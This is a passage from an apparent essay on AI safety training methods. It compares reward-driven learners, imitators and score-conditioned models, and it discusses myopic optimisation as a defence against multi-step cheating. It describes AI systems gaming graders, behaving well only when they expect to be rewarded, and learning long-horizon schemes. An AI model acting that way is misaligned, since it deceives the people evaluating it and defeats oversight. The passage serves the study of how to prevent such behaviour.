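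A learner that responds to consequences is hard to evaluate because it will behave well whenever it expects the test to reward good behaviour. A plain imitator behaves as its demonstrators did, which is a problem for testing only if they behaved differently when watched.

Conditioning on the same grader's scores would not necessarily be safer. To predict which actions go with a high score, a conditioned model also has to learn what the grader rewards, and a request for a high score would then produce the broken promise. The difference is that the behaviour should depend on the request. One could check this by giving a conditioned model the same invented documents and testing it with and without a request for a high score. If developers add the request to every prompt, the difference may not matter much.

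Weaker optimisation could reduce these risks, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that it would reduce performance too much, because it limits an agent's planning everywhere. The report describes limiting how far ahead the rewards reach as more promising. A model then learns from the near-term results of its actions and from an overseer's approval, so training never rewards it for a long scheme that succeeds later. The report cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which this prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps. Developers would still have to be careful about how they choose among the trained models, since selection was enough to make the short-sighted learners in the prisoner's dilemma give up immediate reward for later reward.
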